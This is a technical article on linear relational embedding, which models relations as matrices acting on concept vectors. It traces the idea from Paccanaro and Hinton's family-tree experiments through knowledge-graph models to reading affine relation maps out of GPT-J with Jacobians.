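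One triple can be enough to determine a new vector because a vector in n dimensions has n unknown coordinates, and a triple supplies n equations. For example, if R is the matrix for "+1" and b is the vector for 11, the vector for 10 is R⁻¹b. A matrix has n² unknowns, so a new relation needs at least n triples. In two dimensions the minimum is two, but Paccanaro and Hinton usually needed six to learn "−2" with everything else fixed, or four if all the vectors and matrices could adjust. A likely reason is that the goodness function only requires the right answer to be clearly the nearest, so two triples still leave the matrix some freedom.

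Some family triples are more informative than others. "Pietro has wife Giannina" fixes Pietro's place in the tree, but "Pietro has nephew Giulio" leaves open whether he is a brother of one of Giulio's parents or the husband of one of their sisters. Paccanaro's father appeared in 14 of the 644 triples. When Paccanaro and Hinton left these out and then added only the triple about his wife, the trained model placed him correctly. When they added only a triple about a nephew, it made five errors.

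Paccanaro also tried adding relations and whole families. For the two small trees, a model trained on the other 11 relations and then on four of the 12 "father" triples got all 112 triples right. In the large family, learning a new relation took very many triples because its matrix has far more entries. A model that started from a solution for the English family alone completed both trees after training on 18 of the 56 Italian triples. The English vectors hardly moved, and the Italian vectors formed a rotated copy of them.

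FOIL has the advantage that its rules apply to a new family without any training, but it can only define a relation in terms of the other relations in the data. It could not learn "mother" from "parent", "child" and "spouse", because none of the three indicates a person's sex. Linear relational embedding can learn a matrix for "mother" from the "mother" triples themselves.

### Questions that have no answer

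The nearest-vector rule always returns an answer, even when the question has no correct one, and the user may not know in advance which questions those are. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore argued that a proper test should include every combination of a person and a relation.

For this purpose, Paccanaro and Hinton added a uniform distribution, which has the same height everywhere, to compete with the Gaussians around the concepts. Each relation has its own radius r and its own temperature T, which sets the width of the Gaussians. For a computed point x, the probability of "don't know" is

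P(don't know | x) = exp(−r²/T) / [exp(−r²/T) + Σ_v exp(−|x − v|²/T)].

A concept at distance r from x has the same weight as "don't know", so closer concepts are more probable than "don't know" and farther ones are less probable. If no concept lies within distance r of x, the question has no known answer, and if two concepts do, it has two known answers.

In the example with the three instruments, the distances were 1, 2 and 3. With r = 1.5 and T = 1, trumpet would have a probability of 0.75, "don't know" 0.21 and tuba 0.04. If the distances were 3, 4 and 5, "don't know" would have a probability of 0.999, even though trumpet would still be the nearest instrument.

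The training data also included the unanswerable questions, with "don't know" as the right answer. Of the 288 possible questions about the family trees, 184 have no answer, and together with the 112 triples these make 296 cases. In five dimensions, the trained model was correct on all 296, even when Paccanaro and Hinton held out 26 of them at random. For example, it gave Charlotte exactly two uncles, Arthur and Charles, although the triple for Charles had been held out.

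The 2001 version, with its separate second phase of learning, did equally well. Paccanaro and Hinton used 88 triples to learn the vectors and matrices, then 12 more triples and 12 unanswerable questions to fit the radii and widths. The model answered all 288 questions correctly, though for some of the 12 test triples it assigned part of the probability to "don't know". On the numbers 1 to 50, it assigned the right answer a probability of 1 for all 450 questions, including the 20 with no answer in the range.

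### Sentences as trees

A sentence has parts within parts, so a set of separate triples does not represent it directly. Paccanaro and Hinton extended the method to such structures by using one matrix to combine two vectors into a single vector, and two other matrices to recover the original pair. They took the idea from Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, a neural network that compresses pairs of patterns and reconstructs them. Pollack's network requires hand-chosen codes for the words, while the extended method also learns the words' vectors during training.

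The joining matrix C has n rows and 2n columns, so it can take two vectors of length n placed end to end and return one. If C₁ and C₂ are its left and right halves, the code for a pair (a, b) is C₁a + C₂b. The result has the same length as a and b, so it can become part of a larger pair. For a sentence such as "pretty girl help scientist", with word vectors a, b, c and d, joining the first two words gives a noun phrase and joining the last two gives a verb phrase. Joining the two phrases gives

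s = C₁C₁a + C₁C₂b + C₂C₁c + C₂C₂d.

The matrix products C₁C₂ and C₂C₁ generally differ, so the same word contributes a different vector in each position. A list can be encoded in the same form by pairing its first item with the code for the rest.

The matrix D₁ maps the code of a pair to its left part, and D₂ maps it to its right part. Applying D₁ to s gives the noun phrase, and applying D₁ again gives the adjective. Paccanaro and Hinton reused the "don't know" model to decide when to stop decoding. The decoder reads a computed point as a word if it is near one, and otherwise treats it as a phrase that needs further decoding.

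The test language had 14 words and an agreement rule that split its sentences into two groups. In one group, the adjectives "pretty" and "young" went with the nouns "girl", "woman" and "scientist" and the verbs "help" and "love". In the other, "ugly" and "old" went with "dog", "doctor" and "lawyer" and with "hurt" and "annoy". The last noun could be any of the six, so each group allowed 2 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 72 sentences, or 144 in all. Training used ten sentences from each group and seven-dimensional vectors.

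Paccanaro and Hinton tested which sentences the trained matrices accepted by joining every pair of codes, decoding the result and comparing it with the original pair. A pair counted as well formed if both decoded parts were within a distance of 0.1 of the originals. Of the 14⁴ = 38,416 possible four-word strings, exactly the 144 correct sentences passed. "Pretty girl annoy scientist" and "dog old girl annoy" both failed.

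The matrices enforced agreement by adding vectors. The reconstructed adjective is D₁D₁s, a sum with one term for each word. Paccanaro and Hinton found that the adjective's own term nearly equalled its vector and that the last noun's term was negligible. In a correct sentence, the terms for the first noun and the verb must therefore nearly cancel. The terms from the two groups of words were almost opposite, so a verb from the wrong group adds to the noun's term instead of cancelling it. The reconstruction is then no longer close to the adjective's vector, and the sentence fails the test.

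Getting 144 correct sentences from 20, with no false ones, is striking, but the language was tiny and every sentence had the same structure. The experiment did not test longer lists or deeper trees.

### Why "brother" included oneself

Most of the generalisation errors on the real family made a man his own brother or a woman her own sister. Paccanaro and Hinton found that the matrix for "brother" acted as though the relation meant "son of one's parents", which includes the man himself. The matrix for "sister" had the same fault.

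Finding a person's brother by composing the maps for "father" and "son" cannot exclude the person one started from. Let F and S be the matrices for these two relations, and let a and b be two brothers whose father is f. Then Fa = Fb = f, so SFa = SFb = Sf. The computed point is the same for both brothers, and so is the ranking of people by their distance from it. But the right answers differ, because a's brother is b and b's brother is a. Mapping both brothers to their father removes the difference between them, and no later matrix can restore it.

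A single matrix can get "brother" right without going through the parents. Suppose the brothers are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first coordinate represents what they share and the second distinguishes them. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) swaps them, while the matrix for "father" can give the second coordinate zero weight. Training tended to miss this solution.

One likely reason is that most triples do little to separate brothers, who have the same parents, uncles and aunts. In an experiment with six relations that ignored sex, including "spouse" and "sibling", some people were not separated at all. In two dimensions, Colin and his sister Charlotte received identical vectors, as did Christopher and his wife Penelope. In finding Colin's sibling, for example, Colin himself was then as close a match as Charlotte. Together with some crowding among the other vectors, this caused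 14 errors in 112 triples. In three dimensions, training on all the triples gave no errors.

Paccanaro and Hinton blamed the lack of an explicit mechanism for variable binding, which means keeping track of which individual fills which place in a rule. Under a logical rule for "brother", y is x's brother if y is male, x and y have the same parents, and y is not x. Checking the last condition requires still having x after finding y, but a product of matrices passes on only the current point.

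In 2001, Paccanaro and Hinton also pointed out that the data contain no statement that people cannot be their own brothers. However, the denominator of the goodness function counts the subject as a wrong answer in each "brother" triple used for training. Training therefore somewhat discourages this mistake on those triples, but does not guarantee that the matrix will avoid it on new ones.

The small family trees were a weaker test of this problem because every couple with children has one son and one daughter. "Son of one's parents" therefore correctly answers every "brother" question that has an answer, and the mistake could appear only in questions without one, such as who Arthur's brother is. The 2001 model answered "don't know" to these, but it could distinguish Arthur's case from his sister Victoria's by sex alone. In the real family, a man could have brothers, so the matrix had to distinguish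 between people of the same sex.

### Limits on size and on larger relations

The largest of these family problems had 49 people, and in 2001 Paccanaro and Hinton said the main open question was how well the method would perform on larger problems. In ten dimensions, the matrices for 12 relations require 1,200 numbers, while the vectors for the 49 people require 490. Paccanaro and Hinton suggested building the matrices from a smaller shared set, but did not test this.

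The method can be extended to relations among more than two things by placing the input vectors end to end, as the matrix C illustrates. Paccanaro found that this extension can represent the logical function AND, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, but not XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Adding dimensions does not remove this limit.

Linear relational embedding cannot represent XOR. If 0 and 1 have the vectors u and v, the computed point for input vectors x and y is C₁x + C₂y. For XOR, the points for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must both be nearer to u than to v, so their midpoint must be too. The points for (0, 1) and (1, 0) must both be nearer to v, and so must their midpoint. These requirements contradict each other because both pairs have the same midpoint, ½(C₁ + C₂)(u + v). Paccanaro's non-linear version avoids this constraint because its hidden units apply a non-linear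 function to the sum before the final matrix, and it did learn XOR.

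## What a matrix, an offset or both can express

Paccanaro and Hinton represented each relation by a matrix W, which maps a subject vector s to Ws. The maps that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to transformers also add an offset b, giving Ws + b. A third form uses only the offset, giving s + b. If the vectors have 200 dimensions, the matrix has 40,000 numbers and the offset has 200.

### An offset alone

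An offset moves every subject the same distance in the same direction. This suits "+3" on numbers that do not wrap around, where it is a shift of three places along a line, but not a relation that leads back to its starting point. Suppose "spouse" takes James to Victoria and Victoria to James, with vectors J and V. Then J + b = V and V + b = J, so J + 2b = J. The offset b must therefore be zero, which makes J and V equal. Longer loops fail in the same way. When counting wraps around at 10, adding 1 ten times takes a digit back to itself, so 10b = 0 and all ten digits have the same vector.

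The offset fails here even though the nearest-vector rule allows some error. J + b would have to be closer to V than to J, and V + b closer to J than to V. With d = V − J, the first condition is b·d > ½|d|² and the second is −b·d > ½|d|². Adding them gives 0 > |d|², which is impossible. An offset can work only if the subject is excluded from the possible answers. Then b = 0 works, provided that spouses are each other's nearest neighbours.

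An offset also has difficulty when two subjects share an object. Christopher is the father of both Arthur and Victoria, so to map both exactly to him, A + b must equal V + b, and therefore A = V. The nearest-vector rule does help here, because the two computed points only have to be near Christopher. But adding an offset preserves the distance between subjects, so if both points are within a distance r of Christopher, Arthur and Victoria must be within 2r of each other. For "citizen of", this would put everyone in a country in one small region, whatever else distinguishes them.

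Offsets also can't represent the order in which relations are applied. If m is the offset for "mother" and f the offset for "father", Colin's mother's father is at Colin + m + f and his father's mother is at Colin + f + m. These are the same point, but his mother's father is Christopher and his father's mother is Christine.

Matrices avoid all three problems. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the two coordinates, so it takes (1, 2) to (2, 1) and (2, 1) back to (1, 2). The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) sets the second coordinate to zero, so it takes both (1, 2) and (1, 5) to (1, 0). Applying two matrices in a different order can also change the result. A quarter turn anticlockwise followed by a reflection in the horizontal axis takes (1, 0) to (0, −1), but the reflection followed by the turn takes it to (0, 1). An affine map can do all of this too, since its offset can be zero.

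Each of the three forms computes only one point, so none can return two different objects exactly. For example, the matrix for "aunt" computes only one point for Colin, who has two aunts.

### A constant coordinate

A matrix alone is also limited, because doubling s always doubles Ws. If a single coordinate holds the number k, "+3" must take 1 to 4 and 2 to 5, which no single multiplier can do. The earlier solution for arithmetic avoided this by representing k as the vector (k, 1).

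The same device works for any affine map. Give every vector one more coordinate that always equals 1. The matrix with rows (W, b) and (0, 1) then takes

(s, 1) to (Ws + b, 1).

The result again ends in 1, so one can apply another such matrix to it. The added coordinate leaves all distances unchanged, because the two 1s cancel, so the nearest-vector rule returns the same answers as before. A matrix-only model in n + 1 dimensions can therefore represent everything an affine model can in n dimensions.

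When the vectors are learned, the offset matters little, because training can give them a constant coordinate if one is useful. The vectors learned for the family trees had no such coordinate, because the Italians' vectors were roughly the negatives of the English ones, and no coordinate can equal 1 for both a vector and its negative.

When the vectors are given, a matrix can absorb the offset only if they already contain a constant. That means there must be some vector u with u·s = 1 for every subject s. In that case

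Ws + b = (W + buᵀ)s,

where buᵀ is the matrix that takes s to b multiplied by u·s. If the subject vectors are linearly independent, such a u always exists. With eight examples in a space of several thousand coordinates, a matrix alone can therefore usually match an affine map on all eight. But a u chosen to suit those examples may give 0.4 or 1.7 for a new subject, and the matrix will then add the wrong multiple of b. The hidden vectors of a transformer are given in this sense, so it makes sense to estimate the offset explicitly, as Hernandez and colleagues did. They also tried an offset alone, and the subject vector with no change at all, as baselines.

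### From relations to word prediction and back

The matrix-only form soon turned up in language modelling. Mnih and Hinton (2007), in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, introduced the log-bilinear model, which predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding ones. Each word has a vector, and each position in the context has a matrix. In the notation of Mnih (2010), the model computes a point

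r̂ = Σ_i C_i r_i,

where r_i is the vector of the word at position i and C_i is the matrix for that position. It then gives each word w in the vocabulary a probability proportional to exp(r̂·r_w + b_w), where b_w is a learned bias.

Each context position acts here as a relation between words. The matrix for "comes two words before", for example, maps a word to a prediction of the word two places later. Mnih showed that the whole formula is equivalent to making a separate prediction from each context word, multiplying the predictions and rescaling the result.

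Mnih and Hinton trained the model on 14 million words of Associated Press news, with a vocabulary of about 18,000 words and vectors of length 100. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would give the same average uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better. With ten words of context, the model scored 107.8, compared with 123.2 for the best n-gram model, which relies on counts of short word sequences. The model therefore beat the standard method of the time on this text using a sum of matrix products, with no nonlinear layer between the word vectors and the output probabilities.

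The 2007 version also had an offset, a vector b_r that the model in effect adds to r̂. The 2010 version omits it without losing any expressive power, because b_r only adds b_r·r_w to the score of word w, and the bias b_w can include that amount.

Linear relational embedding looks like an obvious predecessor of Mnih and Hinton's work, since both have Hinton as an author and use learned matrices and a softmax over all candidates. Mnih and Hinton credited the idea of feature vectors to Hinton's 1986 network and Bengio's language model. They did not cite Paccanaro and Hinton, and neither did Mnih three years later.

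*Using matrices to model symbolic relationships* (Sutskever and Hinton, 2008) describes a version of linear relational embedding in which concepts are matrices too. The product of a relation matrix R and a concept matrix A should be close to the matrix of the right answer, as measured by the sum of the squared differences between entries. Multiplying A by R applies R to each column of A separately, so a 4 by 4 concept matrix is equivalent to four vectors that the relation transforms in the same way. The concept and relation matrices each contain 16 numbers, whereas a relation matrix between ordinary vectors of length 16 would need 256.

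This model generalised well on the family trees, with an average of 2 errors on 30 held-out triples over five runs. Its main novelty was that a relation could also be the subject or object of a triple, because relations and concepts now had the same form. For example, (3, plus, +3) means that the matrix for "plus" takes the matrix for 3 to the matrix for "+3". Sutskever and Hinton tested this on arithmetic modulo 12 by removing all 12 ordinary triples for "+4" from the training data, so the model could learn "+4" only from higher-order facts such as (4, plus, +4). It made an average of 2.6 errors on the 12 missing triples over five runs. In the family trees, they removed every "father" triple, and the only remaining fact about "father" was that it is the opposite-sex counterpart of "mother". The model got all 12 "father" triples right in four runs but all of them wrong in the fifth.

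Sutskever and Hinton's first attempt barely beat chance. The original goodness function lets products overshoot, so the product of "plus" and 3 was not close enough to "+3" to work when applied to a number. They solved this by using plain squared distance for the higher-order facts. They kept the original function for the ordinary triples, which prevented everything from collapsing to zero.

Larger sets of triples came with knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts about anything from word meanings to politicians. Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, proposed a model called RESCAL. It has one vector for each thing and one matrix for each relation, as in linear relational embedding, but gives every possible triple the score

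sᵀRo.

RESCAL is trained with squared error to bring the score sᵀRo close to 1 for the triples in the data and close to 0 for all others. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in s and in o separately. It is also the dot product of o with the point Rᵀs, so a subject and a relation still determine a point. But every object on one side of a plane scores above a given threshold, so RESCAL can accept several objects without placing them close together.

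Nickel and colleagues tested RESCAL on the presidents and vice presidents of the United States, hiding the party membership of a tenth of the people at a time. A president and vice president usually belong to the same party, so a model can infer one person's party from the other's. On a measure for which a perfect ranking scores 1, RESCAL scored 0.78, and a factorisation that does not share one vector between a person's roles as subject and object scored 0.44. They attributed the difference to the shared vectors, which pass information about party from one person to the other. Paccanaro and Hinton had made much the same argument against the separate codes of the 1986 network. Nickel and colleagues' review of earlier work covers several other factorisations, including one by Sutskever, but not linear relational embedding.

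### Word analogies

The best-known use of an offset alone is the word analogy. Around 2013, Tomas Mikolov and others reported that in the vectors learned by their program Word2Vec, king − man + woman lies close to queen. Here the offset b is king − man and the subject is "woman".

Eugene Charniak raised a similar question earlier, in a 2008 email exchange that Hinton later put online. He asked about word vectors from a lecture, in which "reading" might be close to "read" on one variable and to "writing" on another. Hinton replied that each word had 100 values, learned by predicting the next word.

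Word2Vec never receives any triples, so the regularity must come from the text. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, set out an explanation based on pointwise mutual information. For a word w and a context word c, this is

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))],

the logarithm of how many times more often than chance the two occur near each other. Suppose "palace" occurs near "man" half as often as chance would predict, and near "royal" 20 times as often. If the two effects are independent, it should occur near a word for a royal man about 10 times as often as chance. Multiplying the rates means adding their logarithms. If this holds for every context word, the list of PMI values for "king" is the sum of the lists for "man" and "royal".

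Word2Vec's vectors are approximately a compressed form of these lists. If the compression is close enough to linear, king ≈ man + royal and queen ≈ woman + royal, and subtracting gives king − man ≈ queen − woman. The same reasoning applies whenever each pair differs by the same change in context, even if no word corresponds to that difference.

Many analogous pairs do not share an offset. Allen and colleagues gave the example "car is to engine as bus is to seats". People may accept this as an analogy, but there is no reason why the words that separate "engine" from "car" should also separate "seats" from "bus". They suggested that this is why earlier studies had such uneven success solving analogies with offsets. A test can also overstate the method's success by excluding the words in the question from the possible answers. If "woman" is excluded, even an offset of zero gives the correct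 answer "queen" when that is the nearest neighbour of "woman".

According to Wang, Gemulla and Li's *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (2018), the analogies nonetheless inspired a knowledge graph model, TransE. TransE, which Bordes and others published in 2013, scores a triple by −|s + b − o|². Wang and colleagues compared it with RESCAL and proved that TransE can't represent some relations, however many dimensions it uses. When the subject and object are the same, s and o cancel, and the score is −|b|² for every such pair. TransE therefore can't represent "admires" if some people admire themselves and others don't, while RESCAL can in two dimensions.

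RESCAL, on the other hand, can reproduce every ranking that TransE produces. Expanding the square gives

−|s + b − o|² = 2s·o − 2s·b + 2b·o − |s|² − |o|² − |b|².

Replacing each vector v with (v, |v|², 1) turns every term into a sum of products. Each product has three factors: a coordinate of the subject, a coordinate of the object and a weight that depends only on the relation, so the weights fit into one matrix. The proof by Wang and colleagues adds n + 1 coordinates to the original n, but the expansion shows that two are enough.

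A model can represent a set of facts without learning anything general from them. Wang and colleagues showed that RESCAL can represent any set of relations if it has as many dimensions as there are things. Each thing then gets its own coordinate, and each relation's matrix is a table of which pairs are true, so the model can store every fact without finding any regularities. Sutskever and Hinton made the same point about linear relational embedding, which has to find regularities only when its vectors have few dimensions.

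### Which relations need which form

Hernandez and colleagues credited the affine form of a relation, in which both the matrix W and the offset b are learned, to Lin and others (2015) and Yang and others (2021). Allen and colleagues used the same PMI values that explain word analogies to work out when a relation should need both a matrix and an offset.

They sorted relations into three types. In a type R relation, the two words share much of their context, as "lodge" and "accommodation" do. Checking for this requires a matrix that keeps the shared part and discards the rest, but no offset. In a type S relation, one word also has some context that the other lacks. For example, "Yellowstone River" has context that "river" lacks. In a type C relation, each word may have context of its own, as in "aircraft has part cabin". Types S and C need a matrix for the shared part and an offset for the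 difference.

To test this, Allen and colleagues trained several models on WN18RR, a graph of about 41,000 word senses from the WordNet dictionary database. TransE has only an offset. MuRE computes Ws + b with a diagonal W, which can stretch or shrink each coordinate but not mix them, and it also learns a bias for each word sense. MuRE-I is MuRE with W fixed as the identity matrix, so it also has only an offset. DistMult and TuckER use bilinear scores without an offset. DistMult's matrices are diagonal, while TuckER builds each full matrix from a smaller shared set, which Paccanaro and Hinton had suggested but not tested. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the right answer ranked in the top ten.

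| Relation | Type | TransE | MuRE-I | DistMult | TuckER | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| derivationally related form | R | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| also see | R | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| is an instance of | S | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| is a kind of | S | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| belongs to the topic | C | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| has part | C | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
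| all relations | | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

MuRE, the only model with both a matrix and an offset, did best overall, and its lead was mostly in types S and C. All five models did well on the first relation in the table. TransE's 0.93 there is consistent with the proof about symmetric relations, because the score only requires a correct answer to rank in the top ten, not first. With a very short offset, the subject itself can rank first and its close relatives just behind it. TransE learned its shortest offset for this relation.

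The comparison gives stronger evidence that the matrix helps than that the offset does. MuRE and MuRE-I differ only in the matrix, which raised the overall score from 0.52 to 0.57. The offset's effect cannot be isolated this way, because the test did not include MuRE without its offset, and DistMult and TuckER, which have no offset, also use a different scoring rule. Such differences can matter more than whether a model uses a matrix, an offset or both. TransE and MuRE-I both use only an offset, but they scored 0.38 and 0.52, a larger gap than any between MuRE-I and the models with matrices. A relation's type does not fully determine its difficulty either. "Is a kind of" is type S and supplied 40 percent of the data, but every model did worse on it than on any type C relation. Allen and colleagues attributed this to its long chains of up to 18 steps.

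A second test gives more support to the offset, which helped the models find true triples. Allen and colleagues had the models classify each triple as true or false, and counted how many held-out true triples they accepted. For "has part", MuRE-I accepted 24 percent and MuRE 22 percent, compared with 5 percent for DistMult and 9 percent for TuckER. MuRE-I also accepted far too many false triples, which the matrix helped MuRE reject. In a sample of positive answers that were not in the data, only about 31 percent of MuRE-I's were correct, compared with about 73 percent of MuRE's.

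The lengths of the learned offsets also fit the theory in MuRE, where they ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 for type R relations and from 1.03 to 2.11 for all the others. The TransE offsets fit the theory less well, since two of those for type C relations were shorter than the one for "also see".

The constant-coordinate argument applies only to a full matrix, which can hold b in a column of its own. MuRE's matrix is diagonal and has no such column, so the offset adds something that W cannot supply, even though the model learns its vectors. TuckER's matrices can hold b, but TuckER still trailed MuRE on WN18RR. On NELL-995, a graph with 200 relations, the two tied at 0.52. Allen and colleagues thought that TuckER gained there from sharing parameters between relations.

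The NELL relation "athlete plays sport" closely resembles "plays the instrument". It is type C, so it should need both a matrix and an offset. TransE scored 0.54 on it, MuRE-I and DistMult 0.58, TuckER 0.60 and MuRE 0.64. This order matches the prediction, but with only 113 test triples, the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

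## How an affine map is read out of a transformer

A trained transformer already has a vector for every subject, so only the matrix and the offset need to be found for each relation. Hernandez and colleagues took the matrix from the model's derivatives, which supply every entry even for a single example. They did this because fitting a map to pairs of subject and object representations would require many pairs. They ran most of their experiments on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, whose hidden vectors have 4,096 coordinates. A matrix between two such vectors has almost 17 million entries, and eight pairs give only 32,768 equations.

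### The computation as a function

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the subject representation at a chosen layer and o the object representation. The model computes o from s and the prompt c, so we can write o = F(s, c). To evaluate F at another vector, one runs the model on the same prompt, replaces s with that vector at the chosen layer, and runs the remaining layers. Since the prompt stays the same, any change in o comes from the change in s.

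F is far from linear, but it is smooth, and close to any one subject s₀ a smooth function is nearly straight. Its slope there is the Jacobian W, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which coordinate i of o changes with coordinate j of s. The first-order Taylor expansion around s₀ is

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀.

If s has a single coordinate and F(s) = s², the slope at s₀ = 3 is 6 and the offset is 9 − 6 × 3 = −9. The line 6s − 9 gives 9.6 at s = 3.1, close to the true value of 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25.

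Xia and Kalita (2025) point out in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* that such an expansion exists for any differentiable function. Finding a W and a b for GPT-J at the subject Miles Davis is therefore not evidence of linearity. The evidence has to come from testing the same W and b on other subjects, at some distance from the point where the derivative was taken.

Back-propagation, which Hinton used to train his 1986 network, also computes these derivatives, but it is slow because each backward pass gives only one row of the matrix. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, needed about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer. Anyone who only wants to apply the map can compute the product of the Jacobian and a vector in a few passes without building the matrix, as Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) did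 in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*.

### Averaging over eight examples

A single Jacobian reflects the peculiarities of one subject, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight. If J_i is the Jacobian at subject s_i in prompt c_i, then

W = (1/8) Σ J_i and b = (1/8) Σ [F(s_i, c_i) − J_i s_i].

Put together, for a new subject s, these give

Ws + b = (1/8) Σ [F(s_i, c_i) + J_i(s − s_i)].

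The fitted map's output for a new subject is the average of eight linear extrapolations, one from each example's known output.

Each prompt also contains the other seven facts as demonstrations, one to a line. For a sport, the prompt might include lines stating that LeBron James plays basketball and Roger Federer plays tennis before the unfinished line about Lionel Messi. The demonstrations make the model more likely to continue with the sport than with another plausible word. Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples because no more would fit on one of their graphics cards, and for most relations the scores had begun to level off after five. They drew the eight at random, repeated the procedure 24 times and averaged the results.

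Because the demonstrations come before the subject, attention can carry information about the relation into s, and the map might then work only on vectors that the prompt has already adapted to the relation. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues applied the maps to subject representations from prompts that contained only the subject's name, and the results were similar.

Averaging gives a fair estimate only under an assumption, which Hernandez and colleagues stated in an appendix. They wrote

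F(s, c) = Ws + b + ε(s),

where ε is whatever the affine map misses, and assumed that both ε and its derivative ε′ average to zero over the subjects of the relation. Differentiating gives F′ = W + ε′, so the average of the Jacobians is W, and the average of F − Ws is likewise b. F may bend at every subject under this assumption, provided that it is too steep at some and too shallow at others by amounts that cancel. If it is too shallow at all of them, the average is too shallow as well, and more examples won't help.

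### Faithfulness

The first test of a fitted map is whether it predicts the same token as the model. Let D be the decoder head. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which

the top token of D(fitted map applied to s) = the top token of D(F(s, c)).

Hernandez and colleagues compare the affine map's prediction with the model's, which is also the correct answer in their tests because they used only subjects for which the model was right. The map's output vector doesn't have to be close to the model's, as long as the top-ranked token is the same for both.

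Only the first token of the object counts, which can make a map look better than it is. The 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens, because so many of their names begin with "University", and the 968 fathers have only 400. For 26 of the 47 relations, the first token does identify the object. Rohweder and colleagues found a worse case in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. Two relations about presidents, birth year and election year, initially had a faithfulness of 1 because the tokenizer treats the space before a year as a separate token, and the model and the map had both predicted only that space. After a correction to the prompt, the scores were 0.74 and 0.79.

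### The scale factor

Hernandez and colleagues found that the fitted maps changed too little from one subject to the next. They corrected this by multiplying the matrix, though not the offset, by a constant β greater than 1:

LRE(s) = βWs + b.

For GPT-J they set β to 2.25 and used that value for every relation.

A derivative can give the correct direction for a change in o but the wrong size. "Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" attributes this to layer normalisation, a step that rescales a hidden vector to a standard size before the next computation uses it. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised form unchanged. GPT-J normalises s before s contributes to o, and it normalises o before the decoder head, so changes of scale do not pass through in the ordinary way.

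To measure the error, they took pairs of subjects and compared the predicted change, W(s₂ − s₁), with the actual one. The actual change is the slope added up along the whole path between the two:

F(s₂) − F(s₁) = ∫ F′(s) ds, from s₁ to s₂.

The actual change was 2.5 times the predicted change for "plays pro sport", 3.1 times for the class an object belongs to, 4.2 times for capital cities and 4.3 times for the birthplace that a first name suggests.

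The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, shows how a slope can be too small at every example. Suppose the examples lie at s = −2 and s = 2, where tanh is −0.96 and 0.96. Its slope is only 0.07 at both points, but the straight line through them has a slope of 1.93/4 = 0.48, because the curve is steeper between them, where its slope reaches 1. The Jacobian estimator gives W = 0.07 and b = 0, so it predicts 0.14 at s = 2, where the true value is 0.96. Setting β to 6.8 makes the estimated line pass through both points. The assumption about averages fails here because ε′, measured relative to the line through the two points, is 0.07 − 0.48 = −0.41 at both examples.

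Something similar probably happens in GPT-J, but the measured factors don't prove it. Hernandez and colleagues counted only the part of the predicted change that pointed the same way as the actual change, so the factors reflect errors in both length and direction. For example, a prediction of the right length that was off by 60 degrees would also produce a factor of 2. Multiplying by β can correct only the length.

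Multiplying W by β can change which token scores highest because the offset b is not scaled with it. Leaving the final normalisation aside, each token's score is the sum of a part from b, which is the same for every subject, and a part from Ws, which is multiplied by β. Suppose b gives guitar 4 points and trumpet 2, and Ws for Miles Davis gives guitar 1 and trumpet 2. Guitar then scores higher when β = 1, by 5 to 4, but trumpet scores higher when β = 2.25, by 6.5 to 6.25.

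When β = 0, the map returns the same answer for every subject. It still agreed with GPT-J 17 percent of the time, averaged over the relations. Mean faithfulness rose to 43 percent at β = 1 and 59 percent at β = 2.25, then fell to 52 percent at β = 5.

Rohweder and colleagues used β a little differently. They also rescaled the offset, so that the prediction became

(1/8) Σ [F(s_i, c_i) + βJ_i(s − s_i)].

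Here β scales only the differences between the new subject and the examples. In the formula of Hernandez and colleagues, it also scales what all the subjects have in common, which adds the constant vector (β − 1)·(1/8) Σ J_i s_i to every prediction. The two versions give the same predictions at β = 1 but can give different top tokens at any other value, so a β chosen for one does not transfer to the other.

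The Jacobian lens, a 2026 tool for reading hidden vectors, averages Jacobians over many prompts and positions, without targeting a particular relation. In the notation of *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), it decodes a hidden vector h as softmax(W_U N(Jh)), where J is the average Jacobian, N the final normalisation and W_U the decoder head. The formula has no offset, so N removes any constant that multiplies J, and a factor like β would have no effect.

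### Changing trumpet to guitar

A map can be faithful but have little to do with how the model works. For example, the instrument may be readable from s even though the model gets its answer from somewhere else. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which they used the fitted map to change the subject representation and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended.

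GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and the same sentence about Cat Stevens with "guitar". Let s and o be the two representations for Miles Davis, and s′ and o′ those for Cat Stevens. If the fitted map is accurate,

o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the offset and leaves o′ − o = βW(s′ − s). Solving for the difference between the two men gives

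s′ − s = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o).

In principle, adding this difference to s should turn the representation of Miles Davis into something close to that of Cat Stevens, as far as the instrument is concerned. In practice the edits were too weak, so Hernandez and colleagues dropped the factor 1/β and used

s + W⁻¹(o′ − o).

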